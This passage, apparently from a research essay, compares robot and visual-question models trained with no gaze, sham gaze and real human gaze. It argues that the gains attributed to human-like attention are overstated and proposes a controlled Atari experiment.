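There is less evidence for the opposite direction, from human-like attention to better performance. Comparing the sham with no gaze at all shows why:

| Experiment | No gaze | Sham gaze | Gaze |
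|---|---|---|---|
| Robots on LIBERO-Spatial | 85.9% | 57.1% (uniform) | 95.5% |
| Visual questions, Gaze-All | 64.2% | 55.8% (shuffled) | 55.9% |
| Visual questions, GGR | 64.2% | 63.4% (shuffled) | 65.3% |

Training with sham gaze did worse than training without gaze every time, so the gap between real and sham gaze overstates the benefit of gaze. For the robots, real gaze was 38.4 points better than sham gaze but only 9.6 points better than ordinary training. In GGR, it was 1.9 points better than sham gaze and 1.1 points better than ordinary training.

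The robot result is the largest gain, but it comes from predicted gaze that may reveal the target. The GGR result is better controlled, but the gain is very small. Gaze-All had higher alignment than GGR before reinforcement learning and was 9.4 points less accurate, so more human-like attention doesn't guarantee better performance. Gaze probably helps some systems by directing them to useful parts of the image, particularly when they have few training examples. These results don't show whether it helps because it is human.

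Atari would be a good place to test this. Researchers could use GABRIL's loss to train otherwise identical agents on real gaze, gaze shuffled within each game, inverted masks, and masks learned from reward. They would need to measure every agent's score and gaze alignment. They should also include reinforcement learning agents, because an imitator that scores eight points in Breakout plays so poorly that almost any extra guidance could help it.
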